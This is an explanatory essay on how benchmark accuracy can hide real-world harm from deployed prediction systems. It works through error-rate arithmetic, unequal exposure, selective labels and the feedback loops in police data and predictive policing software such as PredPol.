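# When Benchmark Accuracy Misleads About Harm: Evaluating AI Systems Where They Are Deployed

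## Why a good test score does not settle who is harmed

Police forces, tax offices, hospitals and welfare agencies use software to pick people out, for example by comparing faces in a street with a watch list or estimating how likely it is that a benefit claim is fraudulent. When the software raises a flag, somebody decides how to respond. Developers usually test such software on a benchmark before release. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, follows Raji and colleagues (2021) in defining a benchmark as one or more datasets plus a metric that together represent a task or ability. A clean benchmark is a fixed, curated test set with known right answers, and testers run it outside the settings where the software is used.

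A test score measures how well a program performs on a particular test set. Who the program harms also depends on where an agency uses it, how often, and what staff do with the cases it flags, so even a program with a valid, excellent score can do most of its harm in one neighbourhood.

### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and they let people compare systems on equal terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends them for organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) that automated tests can be run at scale and consistently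 across models.

The best evidence in favour of benchmarks concerns rankings. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, models that did better on ImageNet, the image-recognition test that dominated the 2010s, also did better on many other datasets. The ranking held even on a dataset that researchers had built to resemble ImageNet as little as possible. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, by closely following the original procedures. Scores on the new sets fell by 3 to 15 per cent, and neither chance nor any obvious change in the pictures seemed to explain the drop.

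So an agency choosing between two vendors may learn from a benchmark which product is better. It will not learn how many people the better product is going to flag by mistake. (With language models even the ranking is shakier. Adding a few weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can reorder the ones at the top.)

### Counting the errors

Suppose a program checks 10,000 cases, and 100 of them are what it is looking for, such as a fraudulent claim or a face on a watchlist.

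| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is how common the condition is among the cases the program examines, here 100 in 10,000, or 1 per cent. The true positive rate is the share of cases with the condition that the program correctly flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the condition that it wrongly flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 189, a little under half. Overall accuracy is 98.9 per cent, but a program that never flagged anyone would score 99 per cent.

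Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which a benchmark's builders set. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026) gives an example from drone inspection of power lines. In its benchmark, 37.9 per cent of the items show a defect, but reported defect rates on real lines are ten to a hundred times lower. For a program with the error rates in the table above, 98 of every 100 flags are correct at the benchmark's base rate. With the same error rates, 78 are correct when defects are ten times rarer, and about 26 when they are a hundred times rarer.

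Most such programs produce a score, and an operator chooses the threshold above which the program raises a flag. Raising the threshold spares more innocent people but misses more real cases. The right setting depends on how much harm a mistake does and to whom. A false positive wastes an interviewer's hour when the program screens job applications, but in a detention decision it keeps someone in jail who would have done nothing wrong if released.

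The choice gets harder when two groups have different base rates, because the error rates then limit one another. Suppose a program screens 1,000 people from each of two groups, with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. In both groups it catches 60 per cent of real cases, and 75 per cent of the people it flags are real cases (its precision). In the group with the higher base rate, it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 innocent, a false positive rate of 20 per cent. In the other group, it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 60 of the 700 innocent, a rate of under 9 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that, in general, precision, false positive rate and the rate of missed cases cannot all be equal across two groups unless their base rates match or the program is perfect. A vendor who promises a program that is "equally accurate for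 everyone" should therefore have to say which rate is equal, because the phrase has no single meaning.

### From an error rate to a number of people

None of these rates is yet a count of people harmed. For that, a simple piece of accounting will do:

wrongful actions on a group = innocent cases examined × false positive rate × chance that a flag is acted on

"Innocent" here means without the condition. A benchmark measures only the middle term. The number of innocent cases examined depends on exposure, which is how often the system examines members of a group or residents of an area. The last term depends on the staff.

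Suppose police use cameras to check passers-by against a watch list in two areas with 10,000 residents each. The false positive rate is 1 in 1,000 in both, but the police run 200,000 scans a year in one area and 20,000 in the other. Because almost no one scanned is on the list, the first area gets about 200 false flags a year and the second about 20. If the people scanned are mostly residents, that is one false flag for every 50 residents in the first area and one for every 500 in the second.

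An auditor who compared error rates would find them equal. Halving the false positive rate would reduce the false flags from 200 and 20 to 100 and 10, which would benefit everyone but leave the ratio at ten to one. To bring the heavily scanned area down to 20 false flags by engineering alone, the developer would need an error rate of 1 in 10,000 there.

Police may have a good reason to scan more in the busy area if more wanted people are there. If that area also yields ten times as many correct matches, each correct match comes with the same number of false flags in both places. But innocent residents of the busy area still bear ten times the burden of those elsewhere, and whether finding more wanted people justifies that burden is a policy question that measuring error rates cannot settle. The case for scanning more there also depends on someone knowing where wanted people are, independently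 of where police have been looking.

The chance that someone acts on a flag can vary just as much. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) discusses a risk score for defendants that is guaranteed to keep racial disparity below some limit if certain thresholds are used. Judges follow such scores only some of the time. If a judge departs from the score more readily for one kind of defendant than another, the guarantee may no longer hold, even if the mathematics behind it is sound.

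Something like this seems to have happened in Kentucky. From 2011 the state required judges to consider a risk score before trial, and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless the judge gave a reason not to. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2019 study by Albright of the results. Judges became more lenient overall, but in the short term white defendants gained more than Black defendants at the same risk level, by 30 per cent among low-risk defendants and 62 per cent among moderate-risk defendants. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out every other cause, but after Albright adjusted for differences between judges, Black defendants' gain was still 25 per cent smaller. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised pilot of a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers.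 Caseworkers largely ignored the tool, so its recommendations could do little harm or good, however accurate they were.

The closest published method to this accounting is for chatbots. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent rely mainly or solely on simple proportions, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. They propose multiplying the share it fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, now an old model, refused 97.8 per cent of self-harm requests and 95.1 per cent of requests for hateful content, so it failed about twice as often on hate. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in the conversations, which made the estimated rate of failures in use about six times as high: 7 in 100,000 queries against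 1 in 100,000. This estimate counts failures without weighing how bad each one is, and a single bad answer about self-harm may matter more than six hateful jokes. The accounting for wrongful actions has the same limit, since it counts a brief question in the street and a night in a cell as one each, and it also leaves out the real cases that the program misses.

### Three gaps between the test and the street

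A good score can mislead for three reasons. The program may perform differently in its new setting, it may perform just as well but examine some people far more than others, or the records that would reveal a problem may exist only where someone looked. An evaluator needs to distinguish these causes because fixing one may not fix another.

The most familiar reason is that a system can perform differently in use than it did in testing. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Liu and colleagues report that when outside researchers checked the model, it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all patients in hospital. Sometimes the cause is that a model has learned a shortcut from its data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model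 that learned to detect collapsed lungs in medical images partly by detecting chest tubes, which doctors insert after they have made the diagnosis. The model would score very well on similar images, but the patients who need it have not yet been diagnosed and so have no tube.

A test set can also hide a failure by including too few of the people it affects. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, note that darker-skinned women made up 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of the images in two standard face benchmarks. A program could do very badly on them and still score well overall. In all these cases, the test result is wrong for the place where the system is used, and a test that better matched that place would correct it.

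The test already gave the right error rate for residents of the heavily scanned area, so a better-matched test would not help them. An evaluator there needs a count of scans by place and by group, which the agency may have but a benchmark will not include.

The missing records are the hardest of the three to deal with, because they undermine the evidence for everything else. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Labels are the known outcomes against which an evaluator marks a program right or wrong, and they are selective when an earlier decision determined which outcomes anyone could see. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) gives an example from his own experience with small loans. He could check whether the borrower repaid when loan officers had approved a loan that the program would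 have refused, but not when they had refused one that the program would have approved, because there was no loan to repay.

In an invented example, loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of those 600 default. A new program would approve the same 600 and another 100 whom the officers turned down. Between 60 and 160 of its approved applicants could default, a rate of about 9 to 23 per cent, and the lender's files alone are not enough to narrow that range. The extra 100 may default at a different rate from approved applicants with similar paperwork because of unobserved factors, which are things the officers saw that are missing from the data, such as something they noticed in an interview. Statistical methods can narrow the range, but they need extra assumptions or a suitable trial.

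The same gap in the data appears wherever an institution screens people before it learns about them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, credit, financial auditing and social media moderation.

Selective labels become a bigger problem when people use the existing record to decide where to look next. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from or is judged by. The loop can occur without a computer, as in Suresh and Guttag's example of factory workers. Suppose two teams each make 100 mistakes a month, and inspectors catch half of the first team's mistakes and a tenth of the second's. The record then shows 50 mistakes for the first team and 10 for the second. A manager who trusts it sends more inspectors to the first team, and they catch even more of its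 mistakes the next month, though neither team has changed how it works. Police records may mislead as a measure of crime for the same reason, since officers do not patrol every neighbourhood equally.

### How researchers came to see the problem

Both of the 2019 papers grew out of research on fairness in machine learning, which at the time mostly meant adjusting a model until some error rate was equal across groups. Selbst and colleagues objected to that work's reliance on abstraction, the practice of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Computer scientists learn this early, and it works very well for writing software, but when applied to a court it leaves out the judge. They called this the framing trap. Their portability trap is the belief that a tool built for one setting can move to another. The same code can sort defendants, borrowers and job applicants,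 so people assume that it will treat all of them properly. Even two courts in the same country may differ enough to make that assumption wrong.

Suresh and Guttag focused more on diagnosis and divided the sources of harm into six types. One type, evaluation bias, arises when the test data do not represent the people on whom the system will be used, or when the metric does not suit the use. Another, deployment bias, arises when people use a system for something other than the problem it was built to solve, as when a court uses a score for the risk of future crime to help set the length of a sentence. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI, still uses both terms. None of the six types specifically covers unequal exposure at equal accuracy, though the factory example comes close.

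Official guidance has since taken up much of this. The International Network now asks evaluators to consider external validity, meaning whether test results hold in real conditions. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that organisations still lack evidence of what happens once a system is in use. In the NIST publication *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write that tests before release mostly take place in controlled environments "that cannot account for real-world dynamics". The practitioners they consulted repeatedly asked for guidance on studying systems in the field.

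## What police patrols do to crime records

Software that forecasts crime or estimates a defendant's chance of rearrest usually learns from police files. Recorded crime means the offences in those files, as distinct from the offences people commit. In 1963 the sociologists John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel argued that crime statistics are not an objective measure of crime. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *ethnostatistics*, they wanted researchers to treat the figures as evidence about the agencies that compile them.

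*Production of Crime Rates* (Black, 1972; first published in 1970) drew on observations of routine police encounters in three cities. Officers were more likely to write up a complaint if the offence was serious, but it also mattered whether the complainant wanted the police to act, how well he knew the suspect, how respectfully he treated the officer and what social class he came from. Black found no evidence of racial discrimination at this step. Still, when two victims reported the same kind of offence, the police could record one complaint and not the other.

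Crime figures still depend partly on how much crime there is. A city with ten times as many recorded murders as its neighbour almost certainly has more murders. The practical problem is to work out how much of a difference between two figures comes from the behaviour of offenders and how much from that of victims and police.

### From an offence to a record

A crime record depends on three things:

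recorded crime = offences committed × share that police learn of × share of those that officers record

Police learn of an offence when somebody reports it or when an officer detects it. A paper from Michigan State University on the FBI's national crime statistics treats victims' failure to report and officers' failure to record as separate flaws. They need separate remedies, because a hotline might persuade more victims to report offences but would not make officers record them.

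Suppose people commit 100 drug offences a year in each of two areas. Police detect 10 per cent of them in the first area and 30 per cent in the second, where they patrol more, and they record everything they detect. The files then contain 10 offences for the first area and 30 for the second. The files would look the same if the second area had three times as much offending and police detected the same share in both. If officers in the first area also let half the people they catch go with an unrecorded warning, the counts become 5 and 30.

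Researchers could recover the true count of 100 offences in both places by dividing the recorded count by the detection and recording rates. But calculating the detection rate requires knowing the true count, so they need a source outside the police files, such as a survey in which people report whether they have been victims of crime.

### Burglary and drug possession

People don't report themselves for carrying drugs, so records of drug possession consist largely of what officers found, which depends on where they went and whom they searched. A burglary victim, by contrast, can call the police whether or not a patrol car passed that day.

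Records of offences with victims are far from complete either. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate from the US national victim survey that people reported only about two in five violent victimisations to the police in 2019. But the records of two areas can still be compared fairly if victims in both report at similar rates. For drug possession, the records can be compared fairly only if police look equally hard in both areas.

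Surveys of drug use offer a rough check on drug arrests. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Racial Disparity in U.S. Drug Arrests* (1995) compared FBI arrest data for 1991 to 1993 with self-reported drug use from a national survey. It estimated the racial disparity at 23 percentage points and attributed 10 of those points to race-neutral factors, leaving 13 unexplained. One possible explanation it raised was that people involved in crime are more likely to deny drug use in surveys.

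More recent figures also show a large racial difference in drug arrests and a small one in drug use. Drug Policy Facts' *Prevalence of Substance Use Among Young People in the US by Race/Ethnicity* reports that 22 per cent of Black 12th-graders in 2022 had used an illicit drug in the past 30 days, compared with 19 per cent of white and 18 per cent of Hispanic 12th-graders. Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute describes a medium-sized jurisdiction where Black men were about six times as likely as white men to be arrested for drug offences. *Epidemiology of drug arrests in the United States* (2024) found that the disparity in arrests persisted in national survey data from 2015 to 2019.

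These comparisons are loose. They compare teenagers across the country with men in one jurisdiction, and a question about the past 30 days does not distinguish daily users from people who tried something once. The Bureau of Justice Statistics arrest figures also combined selling with possession, and people who sell or use drugs on the street are easier to catch than those who do so at home. These problems could explain part of the gap, but they would have to explain a great deal to account for a sixfold difference in arrests when use differed by about a sixth. Enforcement probably explains much of the rest, but these figures cannot establish how much.

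### Patrols deter and detect

The National Academies' *Proactive Policing* (2018) explains that visible patrols are supposed to prevent crime by making would-be offenders think they are more likely to be caught. Patrols also put officers where they can see offences, so more patrols may reduce offending while increasing the share of offences that police discover.

In a hypothetical area, extra patrols reduce drug offences and burglaries from 100 to 80 each. The share of drug offences that police detect rises from 10 to 15 per cent, while victims report half of all burglaries both before and after. Recorded burglaries fall from 50 to 40, but recorded drug offences rise from 10 to 12. Someone relying on these records could conclude that drug offending had increased, although both offences had fallen by a fifth. When offending falls by a fifth, recorded offences still rise if the detection rate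 increases by more than a quarter of its earlier level.

*The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) was the first big attempt to test patrols, and it measured several of these quantities separately. For a year, the researchers varied routine patrols across 15 police beats in Kansas City, Missouri. The beats had about 148,000 residents in total and were matched in groups of three on crime, income, ethnic make-up and other features. In five "reactive" beats, officers stopped routine patrols and entered only to answer calls. Another five beats kept the usual one car each, and five "proactive" beats had two or three times the normal level of patrol.

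Kelling and colleagues supplemented police data with surveys because people can distort crime and arrest figures, deliberately or not. They surveyed about 1,200 households and 110 businesses before and after the experiment, asking whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police.

| What they measured | Comparisons between types of beat | Statistically significant differences |
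|---|---|---|
| Victimisation, from surveys | 69 | 0 |
| Crime in police records | 51 | 1 |
| Victims' reporting to police | 48 | 5 |
| Arrests | 27 | 0 |

Of the 648 comparisons, which included fear of crime and response times, 40 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 32 at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Many people concluded that routine patrols do nothing.

That conclusion was too strong. With only five beats of each type and about 80 households surveyed per beat, the experiment could easily have missed a modest fall in burglary. Police cars also still answered calls in the reactive beats and patrolled their boundaries. In *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?*, Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the original police data without the reactive beats, grouping offences into broader categories to improve the odds of detecting an effect.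 They found signs of a modest reduction in crime where patrols increased, though they call the findings "not unequivocal".

The published lists of recorded crimes and arrests covered offences such as robbery, burglary, assault and shoplifting, but not drug possession. This further gap matters more for drug records. Even if the Kansas City study had shown that patrols don't change the records of the listed offences, it would not have shown how patrols affect records that officers create by finding things, such as drugs.

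*General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"* (Sherman and Weisburd, 1995) reports an experiment in Minneapolis that tested patrols in much smaller areas. Sherman and Weisburd chose 110 hot spots, small clusters of addresses that had generated many calls to the police, and randomly picked 55 to receive extra patrols for a year. On average, those 55 got twice as much police presence as the others. Calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent.

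CrimeSolutions' *Minneapolis Hot Spots Experiment*, a summary from the US Justice Department, explains that the researchers counted calls from citizens separately from calls that officers made to dispatchers, so officers who spotted more offences because they were standing nearby could not inflate the citizens' count. The researchers also sent their own observers to 100 of the sites, who saw about half as much disorder at the hot spots with extra patrols as at those without.

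Both measures had flaws. A resident may tell the officer on the corner about a fight instead of phoning, so calls could fall without any change in fighting. Observers could see where the police were, which could have biased what they recorded. Holidays and heavy workloads also disrupted the patrols over the summer, and a new dispatch system later introduced errors into the data. The researchers analysed four periods and preferred the one that ended in July. Still, the two measures had different weaknesses and both showed less trouble, which makes deterrence the most likely explanation.

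A later review, Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues' *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?* (2024), combined 17 studies of patrols across beats, precincts or whole jurisdictions and found a pattern close to the one in the invented example. The overall fall in crime was 9 per cent by one method and 6 per cent by another, but only the first result was statistically significant. Violent and property crime fell significantly. Drug and disorder offences rose, but not significantly, so the rise could be noise. Still, a rise is what we would expect if patrols deter offences of all kinds but also uncover many more of the ones that nobody reports.

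The evidence on hiring police is firmer. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, studied 242 large American cities between 1981 and 2018. A simple comparison would mislead, since cities may hire police because crime is rising. One of their methods therefore used changes in hiring that came from federal grants, and the other used a second count of police numbers to correct for errors in the first. They estimated what one additional officer does in a year:

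| Outcome | Effect of one more officer | Difference by race, per head of population |
|---|---|---|
| Homicides | 0.06 to 0.1 fewer | Reduction about twice as large for Black victims |
| Serious crimes known to police | 18 to 24 fewer | No data by race |
| Arrests for serious crimes | 1 to 1.6 fewer | Reduction 4 to 6 times as large for Black suspects |
| Arrests for low-level offences | 7 to 22 more | Larger increase for Black people, but the overall gap is uncertain |

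For drug possession and liquor offences, where officers have a lot of discretion, the increase in arrests was 2.5 to 3 times as large for Black people. So hiring police saves lives, disproportionately Black lives, and also leads to many more arrests of Black people for minor offences. The figures imply roughly 120 to 220 extra low-level arrests for each life saved. People will disagree about whether that is worthwhile, and the answer depends a lot on what happens after the arrest.

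After a city hires more police officers, it can expect to record fewer murders and more drug arrests. Anyone who treated drug arrests as a measure of drug use would wrongly conclude that hiring the officers had increased drug use.

### Where officers spend their time

Extra detection would distort comparisons less if police spread their time evenly. Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, used anonymised phone locations to track where officers went in 21 large American cities over ten months of 2017. They identified 9,833 likely patrol officers by looking for phones that went from home to a police station, moved around the city, returned to the station and went home again. They added up officer-hours in each neighbourhood of roughly 1,000 people, excluding phones moving faster than 50 miles an hour.

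The method misses officers whose phones ran none of the apps that supplied data. But the number of officers it found in each city closely tracked official staffing figures, and in New York the officers' apparent home districts were similar to those in police records.

Police spent 3.6 per cent more time in neighbourhoods where the Black share of residents was 10 percentage points higher. When Chen and colleagues compared neighbourhoods only within the same city, the difference was about 5 per cent. After they adjusted for population, education, income, civic engagement and homicides, it was still over 3 per cent. They used homicides as a proxy for crime because homicide counts depend less on police presence than counts of other offences do. Adjusting for recorded drug offences would have been a mistake, because the number recorded depends partly on the patrols they were trying to explain.

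Some of the remaining difference may reflect needs that the adjustment missed, since residents may call the police for reasons that homicides and incomes do not capture. Chen and colleagues do not claim to know whether the extra police presence is too much or too little. The remaining difference also varies by city. In Charlotte, social and economic conditions explained almost all of a large gap between the most Black and most white neighbourhoods. In Austin, the gap was smaller, but these conditions explained less of it. A single national correction for patrol intensity would therefore be wrong for both cities.

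Six of the cities published the locations of arrests, which let the researchers split each neighbourhood's arrest count into hours of police presence and arrests per hour. With the same adjustments, presence accounted for 57 per cent of the additional arrests in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, and arrests per hour for the other 43 per cent. This statistical split does not prove that sending officers elsewhere would remove 57 per cent of the gap, partly because making an arrest takes time, so arrests themselves add to the hours of presence. But if the split is even roughly right, a department whose officers treated everyone they met identically could still produce very unequal arrest records because of where it sends them.

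Neil and MacDonald, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, conclude that reducing arrests at a small number of hot spots could shrink racial disparities across a whole population by a disproportionate amount.

### Arrests for violent crime

Defenders of police data can answer much of this criticism by arguing that drug possession is an unusually bad case. Victims can often describe who robbed or assaulted them, and police have less discretion about whether to arrest for a violent offence. As Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge, earlier researchers found that the racial make-up of violent offenders in victim surveys roughly matches that of people arrested for those crimes. Some experts therefore regard arrests for violence as the fairest available measure of offending, and developers have used them to check tools that predict reoffending.

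The agreement between arrest records and victim surveys is evidence against the idea that racial differences in arrests for violence result mainly from where police patrol. Drug offenses can't be checked this way because there is no victim to survey. Even if the national averages match, arrests may be a poor guide to offending in a particular city.

Fogliato and colleagues tested this with about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each had one victim and one offender, both listed as Black or white. The researchers calculated how often an incident led to an arrest:

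| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Across Tennessee, police arrested Black offenders in simple assaults at a much lower rate than white offenders, the opposite of what most critics of police data would expect. This was largely because half of the incidents involving Black offenders took place in Memphis, where 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 per cent in and around Nashville. Black people made up 89 per cent of the recorded offenders in these assaults in Memphis and 57 per cent in and around Nashville. Within each place, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

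Victim surveys and arrests may agree, even though police arrest such different shares of offenders, partly because two errors offset each other. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that incidents with Black victims are more likely to reach the police, and most violence in their data was between people of the same race. Offences by Black offenders may therefore be reported more often. If police make arrests in a smaller share of them, the final proportions could come out about right. The 16 states may also differ from the country as a whole.

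These results do not contradict the phone data, because Chen and colleagues counted arrests of every kind per hour of police presence, while Fogliato and colleagues counted arrests per known violent offence. A neighbourhood can have more officers, more drug arrests and fewer solved robberies than the one next door. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that arrest rates may be low because police put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police cooperate less. They cannot separate these explanations with their data, and some of the variation could come from departments that fail to submit incidents without an arrest.

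Arrests match offending most closely for murder, where about 70 per cent of cases led to an arrest. Rape is also a serious crime, but only about a quarter of recorded cases led to an arrest, so a tool that learns from arrests will tend to underestimate the risk from rapists. Courts that use rearrest to judge bail decisions have the same problem. If 1,000 people commit one assault each in Memphis and another 1,000 do so in Nashville, the arrest rates above imply 260 arrests in Memphis and 540 in Nashville. A program trained on those arrests would rate the Nashville group as about twice as dangerous. If a developer assumed that arrests always exaggerate offending by Black people and lowered the Memphis scores to compensate, the error would get worse.

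## Predictive policing in Oakland and Los Angeles

Place-based predictive policing software forecasts where crime is likely to happen next, so that police can patrol there first. Other programs rank people instead. Chicago police, for example, drew up a "heat list" of about 400 names. The best-known place-based product was PredPol, from an American company that started in 2012 and renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

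When a department patrols where the software suggests, its officers help produce the records the software learns from next, which can create a feedback loop.

### From past incidents to today's patrols

PredPol divides a city into 500-by-500-foot boxes and scores every box for every shift. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested the method in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, and Jabri (2023) sets out the formula in *Algorithmic Policing*. The formula comes from earthquake research, where one tremor makes another nearby more likely. Its only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes.

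expected crimes per day in a box = background rate + the sum, over past crimes there, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω is how fast the effect fades. Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, or one every 50 days, with θ at 0.3 and ω at 0.1, so that the effect halves in about a week. After burglaries yesterday, a week ago and a month ago, the box scores a little over 0.06. This is three times the score of a box with the same background rate and no recent burglaries, but the chance of a burglary there today is still only 6 per cent.

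The department then patrols the highest-scoring boxes. In the large American jurisdiction that Jabri studied, these were the top 24 in each district on each shift, and PredPol advised officers to spend about six minutes an hour in them.

A developer can test the forecasts by training the software on older records and counting how many later ones fall in the boxes it picks. But both sets of records come from the same police force. Take the two areas from the previous section. Each had 100 drug offences, but police recorded 10 in the first and 30 in the second because they patrolled the second more. Software trained on those records would predict three-quarters of next year's drug crime in the second area. If patrols stay the same, next year's records will again show 10 and 30, and the forecast will look perfect, even though half the offences took place in the first area. In *To predict and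 serve?* (2016), the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac wrote that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac examined how far this happens with a real city's records. Nobody has a full list of Oakland's drug offences, so they estimated where its drug users lived. They combined a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents that matches the city's demographics, with data from a 2011 national health survey on how drug use varies between groups of people. They used these to estimate the number of users in each square of a map.

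The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland, so the squares with more users were mostly those with more people. But in the police records for 2010, neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are poor and not white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records. It produced a forecast for each day of 2011, and they counted how often it flagged each square. Police following the forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. Poor households would also have faced more targeting.

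That run assumed that extra patrols make no difference to how many crimes police find. In another run, Lum and Isaac added 20 per cent to the crimes observed in every targeted square and fed the additional crimes into the next day's forecast. Over the year, the gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and untargeted squares grew much wider than in the original run. This shows that nothing in the algorithm cancels such an effect. Because the 20 per cent was an assumption, the run is not evidence about how Oakland's officers behave. The two-to-one disparity doesn't depend on that assumption, since it comes from the run without feedback.

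The comparison relies on estimates that assume people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum acknowledged in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Drug crime also includes selling, which a count of users misses, and street markets cluster. That could explain a fair part of the concentration, though probably not a ratio of 200. The exercise was also hypothetical, because Oakland's police were not using the algorithm.

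### The urn model

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign and colleagues used an urn model to work out where such a loop leads. The urn holds one ball for each recorded offence, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers an offence, the department adds another ball of the same colour. An area with more recorded offences is therefore more likely to be patrolled, and only the patrolled area can add to its record.

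Say a patrol discovers an offence with probability a in area A and b in area B, and a share p of the balls are red. On an average day, A gains p × a balls and B gains (1 − p) × b. The split holds steady only if new balls arrive in the same proportion as the old ones:

(p × a) / ((1 − p) × b) = p / (1 − p)

The terms in p cancel, which leaves a = b. So if crime differs between the areas at all, no split of patrols between them can last, and the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols.

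If crime is equal in the two areas, any split of patrols can last, including a badly wrong one. Suppose A starts with 10 recorded offences and B with 30, and each patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding an offence in either area. Of the next 100 patrols, 25 go to A and 75 to B, and on average they find 2.5 and 7.5 offences. The record is then 12.5 to 37.5, still one to three, so the next 100 patrols are split the same way. Early luck also persists, because if the urn starts with one ball of each colour and crime is equal, the long-run split is equally likely to fall anywhere between all A and all B.

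The table follows an example in which areas A and B have unequal crime. Each area starts with 10 recorded offences, and the department sends out 100 patrols a round. A patrol finds an offence 10 per cent of the time in A and 20 per cent in B. The table's figures are averages.

| Round | Patrols to B | Found in A | Found in B | Patrols to B with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 50% |
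| 2 | 57% | 4.3 | 11.4 | 57% |
| 3 | 62% | 3.8 | 12.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 3.2 | 13.6 | 63% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.4 | 15.2 | 65% |
| 100 | 92% | 0.8 | 18.4 | 66% |

B has twice as much crime as A, so sending B two-thirds of the patrols would match the crime rates. Without the correction, B's share passes two-thirds in the fifth round and keeps rising.

With chances of 10 and 11 per cent, B still ends up with every patrol in theory, but this can take a very long time. Starting from 10 records each, the files would have to grow past two million offences before B had even three-quarters of them. Real software could give one area every patrol much sooner, because PredPol flags the highest scores instead of drawing lots. If two areas with equal crime have 10 and 11 recorded offences and the department can patrol only one, the area with 11 gets every patrol from the first day.

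Offences that residents report behave differently, because they reach the files wherever the officers are. Suppose that in each round residents report 5 offences in A and 10 in B. If p now stands for B's share of the patrols, it settles where

p = (10 + 20p) / (25 + 10p)

which gives about 78 per cent. With four times as many reports it settles at 70 per cent. So reports weaken the loop without removing it. Only if the department leaves out what its patrols discover does B's share settle at the correct 67 per cent. (If crime is equal in the two areas, even a trickle of accurate reports eventually pulls the split to half and half.)

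Ensign and colleagues' correction gives less weight to discoveries in areas where police were more likely to be. A simple version divides each area's discoveries by its share of the patrols. In round 2, 43 patrols in A found 4.3 offences and 57 in B found 11.4, so dividing recovers the true rates of 10 and 20 per cent. The last column of the table shows the resulting patrols. I halved the corrected counts so that both versions start alike.

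To use this correction, a department needs a reliable log of patrols and has to send some patrols to every area, since an area without patrols has no discoveries to scale up. The correction also assumes that a patrol uncovers the same fraction of offences in each area. If officers search people more aggressively in B, the corrected figures will still overstate crime there.

### What the vendors say

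PredPol objected that the Oakland study does not describe any product on the market. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that the company has said it uses no drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. Azavea, which created the rival product HunchLab, said that it also relied on victims' reports, mainly of property and violent crime.

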